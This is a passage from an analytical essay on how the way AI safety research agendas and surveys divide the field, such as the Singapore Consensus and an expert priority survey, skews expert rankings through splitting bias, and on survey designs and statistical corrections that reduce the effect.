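Both editions have 13 sections, but seven covered risk assessment in 2025 and only five did in 2026. If someone had used each contents page as a survey and asked experts to divide 100 points among the sections, an equal split would have given risk assessment 54 points in 2025 and 38 in 2026. If experts' answers had moved a quarter of the way toward an equal split, risk assessment would have lost about four points even with no change in their beliefs. A reader could easily have mistaken this drop for declining interest in evaluating AI.

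Dangerous capabilities lost their section and became one of five topics under "System Evaluations", but the 2026 text does not treat them as less important. It warns that improving these evaluations may be critical within several months, and it lists harder tests of hacking ability as a priority. The sections were probably merged because audits, benchmarks and capability tests use similar methods.

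Old divisions can also carry over by accident from one edition to the next, as in two harmless slips. The 2026 chapter on risk assessment refers readers to section 1.6, but the chapter now ends at 1.5. The 2025 edition has the same reference. The overview of the development chapter still separates settings with one stakeholder from settings with several, although the section it introduces no longer uses that division.

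### Several possible surveys in one document

Someone building a survey from the 2026 edition would first have to choose which level of heading to use. The main report has four areas and 13 sections, or 21 entries if numbered subsections replace the sections that contain them. The table shows each area's share of the list at each level.

| Area | List of 4 areas | List of 13 sections | List of 21 entries |
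|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1 (25%) | 5 (38%) | 5 (24%) |
| Development | 1 (25%) | 3 (23%) | 11 (52%) |
| Control | 1 (25%) | 2 (15%) | 2 (10%) |
| Societal resilience | 1 (25%) | 3 (23%) | 3 (14%) |

The parts of the development chapter are numbered more finely than those of the other chapters, so development has fewer entries than risk assessment on the middle list but more than twice as many on the longest. Suppose an expert thinks all four areas deserve equal funding, and her pull toward giving every entry an equal share is 0.25. She would report 25% for development on the shortest list and 32% on the longest, while her figure for control would fall from 25% to 21%.

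The same document also has a second taxonomy, for policymakers, that sorts the research into seven areas: hacking, biological and chemical security, child safety and image-based abuse, mental health and consumer protection, AI agents in the economy, models that anyone can download, and loss of control. Under each area, the document lists priorities and cites the relevant sections of the main report. Many sections appear under more than one area. The section on monitoring the AI ecosystem appears under six of the seven, and the one on evaluations appears under five.

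Five of the main report's 21 entries, including the one that contains interpretability, aren't cited under any policy area. A survey based on the policy areas might therefore have no entry on understanding how models work, while one based on the main report would. Dangerous-capability tests would be much more prominent on the policy list, because they appear under hacking, biological and chemical security, and loss of control. The contributors agreed to both lists at the same time, so the difference can't come from a change of opinion.

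Interpretability is missing from the policy list because sorting by type of harm favours work with an obvious use against a particular harm. A filter that removes weapons recipes from training data fits under biological security. Interpretability could help with several harms but isn't an obvious first choice against child abuse images or online scams. The 2026 paper also says it's unclear whether the newest interpretability methods are broadly useful or better than simpler ones, so the omission may be deliberate.

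### Four subjects in ten lists

The next table shows how ten lists treat interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, oversight of AI agents, and the risks of many agents interacting. "No entry" means the list has no heading or item of that name, though its text may mention the subject.

| List | Interpretability | Dangerous-capability evaluations | Oversight of AI agents | Multi-agent risks |
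|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anwar and colleagues, 2024 | 1 challenge, under methods | No entry, discussed under misuse | 1 heading, under the challenge on AI agents | 1 challenge with 5 headings, under scientific understanding |
| O'Brien and colleagues, 2025 | 7 items, own category | 4 items, own category | 1 item, under single-agent risks | 6 items, own category, plus 3 under cooperative AI |
| Schuett and colleagues, 2023 | No entry | 1 practice | No entry | No entry |
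| AI security agenda, 2026 | No theme | No theme | Part of the theme on AI agents | No theme |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | No section, part of verification under development | 1 section, under risk assessment | No section | No section |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Half of 1 subsection, under development | 1 of 5 topics in a section, under risk assessment | Spread over development, control and resilience | 1 subsection and half of another, under development |
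| Singapore policy areas, 2026 | No entry | Part of 3 areas | Part of the area on AI agents | Part of 2 areas |
| Open Philanthropy, 2025 | 7 areas, in the group on model transparency | No entry | No entry, nearest is control evaluations | Part of 1 area, on hidden reasoning and messages |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | 1 topic, under misalignment | 1 topic, under misuse | Part of monitoring, under misalignment | Named as a structural risk, not covered in depth |
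| Alignment Project, 2025 | 1 field | No entry | Part of the field on monitoring and testing AI | No entry, nearest is game theory |

Two of the lists have seven entries on interpretability, and several others have none. The two sets of seven differ in scope. O'Brien and colleagues include explanations for users and documentation of how models were built, while Open Philanthropy's group includes models designed to be easier to understand from the start. The survey has an eighth item, on making models easier to interpret through changes in pretraining, but puts it in the training category, so an interpretability specialist who chose only her own category would not have rated it.

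A subject's absence from a list usually reflects the list's purpose more than the subject's value. Open Philanthropy left capability evaluations out of its call for technical proposals because it had a separate call for them. Schuett and colleagues asked what companies should do, and "study interpretability" isn't the kind of rule a company adopts. A survey organiser who combined these lists into a complete one would have to check each gap, because some are deliberate and others are oversights.

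The balance between interpretability and multi-agent research varies greatly from list to list. O'Brien and colleagues' survey has seven items on interpretability and six on multi-agent research, or nine including cooperative AI. Open Philanthropy's list has seven areas on interpretability and part of one on multi-agent research. The 2026 Singapore report has half a subsection on interpretability and about one and a half on multi-agent work. All three lists come from people who know the field well, and each is reasonable for its own purpose. But if each were used as a survey with separate ratings, the two subjects' chances of filling the top ten would vary greatly by list.

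No list gives oversight of agents several items of its own, although AI agents were a main topic of the 2026 conference. Part of the reason is that the subject reasonably fits under several headings. The 2026 Singapore report discusses restricting what agents can do as part of building them, using simpler AI systems to block dangerous actions as part of control, and checking agents' identities as part of resilience. Someone counting headings would conclude that the subject was neglected, but the conference also produced a companion report on it.

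### Why an agenda can be uneven

People usually read only a few sections of a research agenda at a time. A doctoral student looking for a topic reads the chapter closest to her interests, and a regulator worried about fraud reads about fraud. The number of headings given to other subjects doesn't affect either of them. The author can also explain in the text why a subject matters, as the Singapore Consensus does for dangerous capabilities, which no longer have their own section.

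A subject often gets extra headings for good reasons. It may have many separate methods that need different specialists, or it may be new, so readers need more guidance. The companion report on agents has ten principles, including limiting an agent's permissions, making its actions traceable and being able to stop it. Agents got this much space because companies were rapidly adopting them and wanted advice. If a survey organiser added the ten principles to the main report's 21 entries, they would make up almost a third of the list, not counting the main report's existing entries on agents.

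The number of entries a subject has on a list affects how it fares in the ranking. The scores don't show why the list's author included ten entries on agents.

Overlap between research areas is also less of a problem in an agenda than in a survey. The 2025 Singapore edition draws its three areas as overlapping circles and notes that a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons belongs to a different area depending on whether the "system" is the language model alone or the model together with its filter. A reader can accept this ambiguity, but a survey respondent dividing 100 points has to guess which entry should receive the points for filters, and different respondents may guess differently.

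An agenda that divides the field unevenly can still mislead a funder who splits money equally among its chapters. If a call for proposals leaves out a subject, researchers who study it may also not apply, and the funder could conclude from the few applications that nobody wants to work on it.

The Singapore contributors acknowledge in the conclusion of the 2026 edition that they don't all agree on how best to prioritise the research. They agree mainly on what belongs in the document. A survey organiser who turned the sections into equal items would be treating them as comparable in size, an assumption the contributors never made.

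### What a survey takes from its source

A survey based on an existing agenda usually divides topics about as finely as the agenda does. The four items on single agents in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues closely follow five headings in Anwar and colleagues' overview: agents that keep learning, vague goals, the side effects of pursuing goals, oversight and monitoring, and the tools that agents can use. The survey combines the first and third and keeps the other three, including the technical term "affordances" for an agent's tools. Consultations with 15 experts changed some of the survey's list, but this part kept the overview's structure.

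Anwar and colleagues used those five headings to explain how agents differ from ordinary chatbots and had no reason to make them equally broad. When the headings became survey items, respondents had to rate each as if it were a comparable $10 million investment, although building monitoring tools and understanding lifelong learning may be projects of very different sizes.

Organisers can also change the granularity without noticing, by keeping some of a source's topics whole and splitting others into several items. Anwar and colleagues treated jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), data poisoning and multi-agent safety as one challenge each. In the survey, jailbreaks and poisoning each became one item within the robustness category, while multi-agent safety became a category of six items. The difference may be justified, since multi-agent safety arguably covers more kinds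 of work. But the six-to-one ratio has no basis in the source, so it must come from the survey itself.

Lists also borrow from one another, so they are less independent than they look. The 2025 Singapore edition cites 13 earlier sources besides the International AI Safety Report, including Anwar and colleagues and the catalogue by Slattery and colleagues that supplied the 24 risks in the Delphi study. It also cites work by Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, and staff from both organizations contributed to both editions. So did Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*.

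The Singapore case also shows that organisers can borrow a source's contents without its structure. The 2025 writers couldn't combine their sources' headings because the sources used "non-equivalent definitions and classification schemes". They re-sorted the research by stage instead, and said their definitions weren't meant to be better than anyone else's. Their grouping is uneven in its own way, but it doesn't use Anwar and colleagues' three groups.

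A list's age also affects which areas it includes. O'Brien and colleagues settled their list at the end of 2024, using an overview from that April. The 2026 Singapore edition has a subsection on models that anyone can download and a topic on models that notice they are being tested, and it discusses companies that use AI to oversee their own AI. None of these has a separate item in the survey, although some items partly cover them. The change is larger for AI agents. At least three of the ten principles in the companion report (auditability, checks while an agent is running, and human oversight) would fit within the survey's single item on monitoring agents. An organiser who started from the companion report would probably list them separately, giving oversight of agents at least three entries in the ranking instead of one.

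## Designing and analysing surveys so that the list matters less

Organisers need a list, but they can choose how to write and present it and how to analyse the answers. Most of the evidence on these choices comes from decision analysis, a field that helps people weigh conflicting objectives such as cost and environmental damage. In that field, splitting bias is the extra weight an objective gets when a form divides it into parts. Research areas aren't objectives, so this evidence bears only indirectly on priority surveys.

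### Writing the list

If organisers ask experts to name the most promising work before showing them a list, the list can't shape the answers, and the answers also show what the list lacks. Schuman and Presser's questions about jobs give indirect support, since most people who weren't shown a card listing possible answers gave answers that weren't on it. But the study compared separate groups, so it doesn't show how an open question affects the ratings that the same person gives a few minutes later. People might rate the areas they have just named more generously. Sorting the free answers should be manageable, since 53 people naming three areas each would produce only 159 answers, which two researchers could sort independently and compare.

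The organisers can also state a rule for how finely to divide the field, for example that every item should be able to use the same budget well. O'Brien and colleagues asked how much progress $10 million over two years would bring in each area, but they didn't divide the field to fit that sum. Following the rule would mean merging subjects too small to use $10 million well and splitting subjects that could use several times as much. If interpretability could use $40 million, it would be split into four items.

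The number of places a subject holds in the top ten would then indicate how much promising work it offers. Six places would mean about $60 million of work, and a funder with $100 million could pay for the whole top ten. But somebody has to estimate how much money each subject could absorb, and a team that is enthusiastic about interpretability will probably give it a generous figure. Publishing the estimates would at least let readers challenge them. No experiment seems to have tested whether the rule makes rankings more stable, so the case for it rests only on reasoning so far.

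Decision analysts usually recommend short, balanced lists. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, examined 61 environmental and energy decisions in which people had weighted a set of objectives. They advise organisers with more than 15 objectives to consider simplifying the list. In all ten cases with more than 20 objectives, over two-thirds of the objectives received a weight of 5% or less. In three cases with 17 to 27 objectives, the five to eight least important ones together received as much weight as the most important one. This may reflect what people wanted, but Marttunen and colleagues think it just as possible that the length of the list caused it.

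A balanced list divides every category into the same number of items. This conflicts with the budget rule, which gives larger subjects more items. Balance is the safer choice when experts divide points and nobody can say which subjects are larger, because any pull towards equal shares then benefits every category equally. But it also implies that the categories, which the organisers chose, all deserve the same starting share.

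Asking experts to draw up the list themselves makes it less dependent on one team's view of the field. But experts propose the work they know, and they often propose the same thing in different words, so whoever merges the duplicates decides how broad or narrow each area is. Having one group of experts write the list and another rate it prevents anyone from scoring their own proposal, though in a small field this could leave too few people for either task.

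### Warnings and training

Telling respondents about splitting bias takes little effort, and in at least one study it may have helped. In *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008) tested whether instruction and training would reduce the bias in a real decision about regulating a system of lakes and rivers. University students and local residents weighted the same attributes on forms that divided them differently. Most of the students avoided the bias, but nearly all the residents showed it. The total weight residents gave to a group of attributes grew in proportion to the number of parts the form divided it into.

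AI researchers may be more like the students, since they are used to numbers and can follow an explanation of the bias. But the residents had a personal stake in the lake, as experts do in their own fields, and the study doesn't show which difference between the groups mattered. According to Marttunen and colleagues, earlier experiments also found splitting bias in people who had been told to avoid it. The top decision analysts Fox and Clemen tested had more training than any survey could offer and still leaned towards equal shares.

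Respondents also can't tell from a warning how far to adjust their scores. An expert who knows the list has four items on evaluations and one on interpretability may cut her scores for evaluations too much, or cut them when she hadn't inflated them. A paragraph of explanation is worth including, but organisers shouldn't rely on it to fix an uneven list.

### Judging whole areas as well as their parts

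If experts rate both interpretability as a whole and its seven parts, the organisers don't have to guess how the parts would combine. They can also check the answers against the rule that a whole area should be at least as important as its most important part. In the 2025 survey, where a typical respondent rated items in about two categories, adding ratings of whole categories would have meant about four more questions per person, one on importance and one on tractability for each category.

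The order of the questions affects the answers. Someone who has just rated seven kinds of interpretability will have them in mind when she rates interpretability as a whole, and someone who rates the whole first may try to keep her later answers consistent with it. Some decision analysts hide the sub-objectives until people have weighted each main objective. A survey could similarly hide the subareas until experts have rated the main areas, or it could randomise the order and compare the results.

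Surveys in which experts divide points can use the same two steps. Experts first divide 100 points among the main areas, then divide each area's points among its parts. Splitting an area into more parts then can't take points from other areas. But this creates a new problem that Marttunen and colleagues call asymmetry bias. Suppose area A has two parts, area B has five, and an expert thinks all seven parts are equally valuable. B should receive 2.5 times as many points as A, or about 71 to 29. If she instead gives each area 50 points because both seem important, each part of A gets 25 points and each part of B gets 10.

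Marttunen and colleagues found signs of this in real decisions. In 85% of 65 sets of weights, the detailed objective with the highest weight belonged to the smallest group. This could be partly because small groups tend to contain broader objectives, which deserve more weight. The researchers recommend asking questions that compare parts from different groups. In the example, the organiser would ask the expert whether a part of A really matters 2.5 times as much as a part of B, and the expert would notice that she doesn't think so.

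### Testing several lists at once

Random assignment is the only remedy that measures how the list affects experts' judgments. The organisers write two or more lists, assign each expert to one of them by chance, and compare the scores for an item that appears on every list. The number of experts needed for each list is about

n = 15.7 × SD² ÷ d²

where SD is the standard deviation of individual ratings and d is the smallest difference the organisers want to detect. The 15.7 comes from the usual statistical standards, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With an SD of 1 and a difference of half a scale point, n is 15.7 ÷ 0.25, or about 63.

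The table also shows how much experts disagreed on two items in O'Brien and colleagues' survey. The standard deviation of the importance ratings was about 0.6 for detecting hidden capabilities and about 1.6 for designs that developers can verify are safe.

| Difference to detect | SD 0.6 | SD 1 | SD 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points | 90 per list | 251 per list | 643 per list |
| 0.5 points | 23 per list | 63 per list | 161 per list |
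| 1 point | 6 per list | 16 per list | 40 per list |

The 2025 survey had 53 respondents, fewer than the 63 needed for one list if ratings have an SD of 1. The shortfall is much larger because respondents rated only their own categories, and the average item received 5.2 ratings. At that rate, collecting 63 ratings of every item on each of two lists would take nearly 1,300 respondents. About one in ten of the people O'Brien and colleagues invited took part, so the organisers would have to invite about 12,500 people.

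Organisers who want to know only whether naming an area's parts raises its score on average can use a simpler design. They could give each respondent a general description for a randomly chosen half of her items and a list of parts for the other half. The 546 assessments in the 2025 survey would have made two groups of 273, enough to detect an average difference of about a quarter of a point if the ratings were independent. The result would not be reliable for any single area, but it would show whether the 2025 panel was as sensitive to descriptions as the people in the unpacking experiments.

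Asking the same experts to judge two lists also takes far fewer people. If a person's two ratings of an item have a correlation of 0.5, about 32 experts would be enough to detect a half-point difference, instead of 126 split between two groups. But the experts might remember and repeat their earlier answers, which would hide the effect. Leaving a few weeks between the lists would help, though some people would drop out.

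AI surveys already randomise the wording of questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey in which random subsets of the 2,778 participants received different versions of questions on the same topic, and each person kept one kind of wording throughout to avoid confusion. A survey of that size could easily assign participants at random to one of two lists of research areas, although many of them wouldn't be safety specialists. Brief searches found no AI safety priority survey that randomly varied the list itself.

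### Removing the pull towards equal shares

When experts divide points or probability, an analyst can try to calculate what they would have said without the pull towards equal shares. If she knows the strength of the pull, w, she only has to reverse the formula for partition dependence:

believed share = (reported share − w × equal share) ÷ (1 − w)

For an area listed as several items, the equal share is its proportion of the items on the list. In the earlier example, evaluations made up four of eight items and received 38 points from an expert with a w of 0.4. The formula gives (38 − 20) ÷ 0.6, or 30, which is what she believed. But the result depends heavily on w. The pulls implied by Ding and Feldman's experiments ranged from 0.04 to 0.47. Across that range, the same 38 points could reflect a belief from 27% to nearly 38%.

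Each expert's w therefore has to come from her own answers. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* proposes a method that requires no guess. It relies on interior additivity, the property that differences between answers add up correctly even when the answers themselves don't.

Suppose an expert answers three questions with two boxes each. She compares evaluations with everything else, then interpretability with everything else, then the two together with everything else. She believes that evaluations deserve 30% and interpretability 20%, and her w is 0.4. An equal share is 50% every time, so the pull adds 20 points to each answer:

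- evaluations: 20 + 0.6 × 30 = 38%
- interpretability: 20 + 0.6 × 20 = 32%
- both together: 20 + 0.6 × 50 = 50%

Subtracting the first answer from the last gives 12, which is 0.6 × 20. The 20 points in both answers cancel out, leaving the expert's belief about interpretability on a smaller scale. If the analyst gets such a difference for every area, she can scale the differences up to add to 100%. She can also calculate w directly from the three answers. The separate answers add up to 70%, which is 20 points more than the joint answer, and 20 ÷ 50 is 0.4.

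The paper describes the evidence for its method as preliminary, and it deals with probabilities for continuous quantities such as prices, so using the method for research areas is an extrapolation. The arithmetic also fails if respondents try to be consistent. An expert who remembers writing 38 and 32 may add them and answer 70 to the last question, and the analyst would then conclude that she had no bias.

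Researchers call the influence of a person's earlier answers on later ones carryover. A Johns Hopkins University project, reported on the grants database Grantome, treated each stated probability as a mixture of the person's real opinion, an obvious starting point such as 50:50, and their previous answers. The team asked several overlapping questions to estimate how much each contributed. It tested the model on answers from students and from a broad range of people in a web survey, and found both partition dependence and carryover for most questions and most people. Changing the order or format of the questions reduced the biases but didn't eliminate them.

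*Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (2016) applies a similar model to two sets of expert answers and finds that the bias can depend on whether questions share a page. Survey organisers already vary this layout for other reasons. The survey in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) showed each of 18 risks on its own page, in random order, so respondents never saw the whole list at once. It is unknown whether this made their answers less sensitive to the list.

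Estimating w from a panel's average would be a mistake, because average weights tend to become more even in large groups and don't describe individuals (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998, *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*). If one expert gives interpretability 90 points and security 10, and another does the reverse, the averages are 50 and 50. An analyst using only those averages would conclude that w was 1, although neither expert showed any pull.

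*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* offers a similar correction for the weights of criteria. It assumes that people start with equal weights within each group on the form and adjust too little. It estimates the bias from the answers of an electric utility's employees, who weighted environmental and economic attributes of plans for expanding the electricity system. Marttunen and colleagues say that the results supported this account, but they found no sign that people gave equal weights in their own 61 cases, where the highest weight for a main objective averaged 43% and the lowest 15%. Even weights this uneven could have been pulled partway towards equality, but a correction that overestimates the pull would spread them further apart than people intended.

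Corrected figures are therefore best published alongside the originals. The Johns Hopkins report also suggests this, because comparing the two sets shows whether a study's conclusion depends on the bias. These corrections don't apply to separate ratings.

### Combining experts who divide the field differently

Organisers could also let each expert use her own categories. *Combining the Opinions of Experts Who Partition Events Differently* argues that forcing everyone to use the same categories could make their probabilities less informative, and offers a way to update a client's beliefs from answers that use different ones. An expert who sorts AI risks by who causes the harm may give poor answers on a form that sorts them by type of damage.

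For research areas, it is hard to find a level of detail at which experts' answers are comparable. Suppose one expert gives 30 points to evaluations, and another gives 12 to tests of hacking skills, 10 to tests for deception and 15 to "misalignment research", which includes some evaluations. The second expert's total for evaluations is somewhere between 22 and 37. The organisers would have to ask her for the exact figure, or report results only for areas broad enough to contain everyone's divisions.

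*Aggregating forecasts of chance from incoherent and abstaining experts* addresses a related problem by extending simple averaging to experts whose probabilities are inconsistent with one another and who assess only the events they feel comfortable with. On real forecasting data, the method was computationally efficient and performed well compared with rival methods. A priority survey would have no outcomes to test it against, so the organisers couldn't tell which way of combining the answers was more accurate.

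### Reporting how stable each area is

After the answers are collected, the easiest remedy is to recalculate the ranking under several plausible groupings and report how often each area stays near the top. Position as a share of the list is a fairer measure than a fixed "top ten", because ten places are 13% of a list of 76 entries and two-thirds of a list of 15.

The table applies this to the 2025 survey, using the merged scores already calculated. It tracks two items, the tests of dangerous capabilities in specific domains and the measurement of cyber threats, using the score of whichever entry contains each one.

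| Grouping | Entries | Tests of dangerous capabilities | Measuring cyber threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 76 | 2nd (top 3%) | 9th (top 12%) |
| Three domain tests merged | 74 | 2nd (top 3%) | 7th (top 9%) |
| Six dangerous-capability areas merged | 71 | 3rd (top 4%) | 3rd (top 4%) |
| All 12 evaluation areas merged | 65 | 6th (top 9%) | 6th (top 9%) |
| Every category merged | 15 | 1st (top 7%) | 10th (top 67%) |

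The tests stay in the top tenth under all five groupings. Measuring cyber threats is in the top tenth under three, and falls far down the list when it shares an entry with the rest of cybersecurity. A funder can be fairly confident that the tests' high rank doesn't come from the way the list divides the field, but should judge the cyber item on its own merits.

Three of the four regroupings change only the evaluation items, so this is a limited test. A thorough test would also regroup the items on other subjects, perhaps using the categories in the Singapore Consensus or a funder's call for proposals. Analysts should choose the groupings before seeing the scores, because afterwards they could pick the ones that favour their conclusion. They should also vary the panel, for example by leaving out each respondent in turn, because an item with three ratings can move several places in the ranking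 when one rating changes.

### No list is neutral

Someone could object that these methods have no correct ranking to recover, because every list divides the field somehow, and using five lists just produces five rankings, each with its own assumptions. *How many alternatives?* (2009) supports part of this objection, arguing that in many practical situations the "right" division of the possibilities is open to dispute or incomplete, because nobody knows all the possibilities in advance.

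Researchers can measure how stable a ranking is without having a correct list. If an area stays near the top whether the list is coarse or fine, and whether it is sorted by technique or by type of harm, readers have reason to trust the result even if they disagree about the best taxonomy. If its rank depends on one division, they know they would have to defend that division to rely on the result. However, this test covers only the lists somebody tried. Five lists based on the same overview may all leave out the same work, and regrouping their items won't add it.

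*How many alternatives?* also considers how a person's preferences might determine which partition to use. A funder who makes grants of about $10 million has reason to prefer a list with items of that size, while a government deciding which institute to create has reason to prefer one with larger items. Neither list is neutral, but each suits its decision, and a survey designed for one decision can mislead a reader who faces the other.

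### A checklist for reading a published ranking

- Find the complete list, including items without a score, and look for subjects that are missing from it.
- Count how many items each subject has before counting its places in the top ten.
- Look for a stated rule on the size of items. If there is none, assume that they differ in size.
- Check the response format. Splitting usually helps an area under separate ratings and hurts it when each expert makes a single choice.
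- See how many people rated each item, and whether the same people rated the items you want to compare.
- Read the item's name and description beside the rating question, and check whether some items mention the harm in question and others leave the respondent to work it out.
- Merge the items on the subject that interests you, average their scores and see where the subject lands.
- Check whether the organisers tried a second list. If they didn't, give little weight to small differences in rank between subjects.
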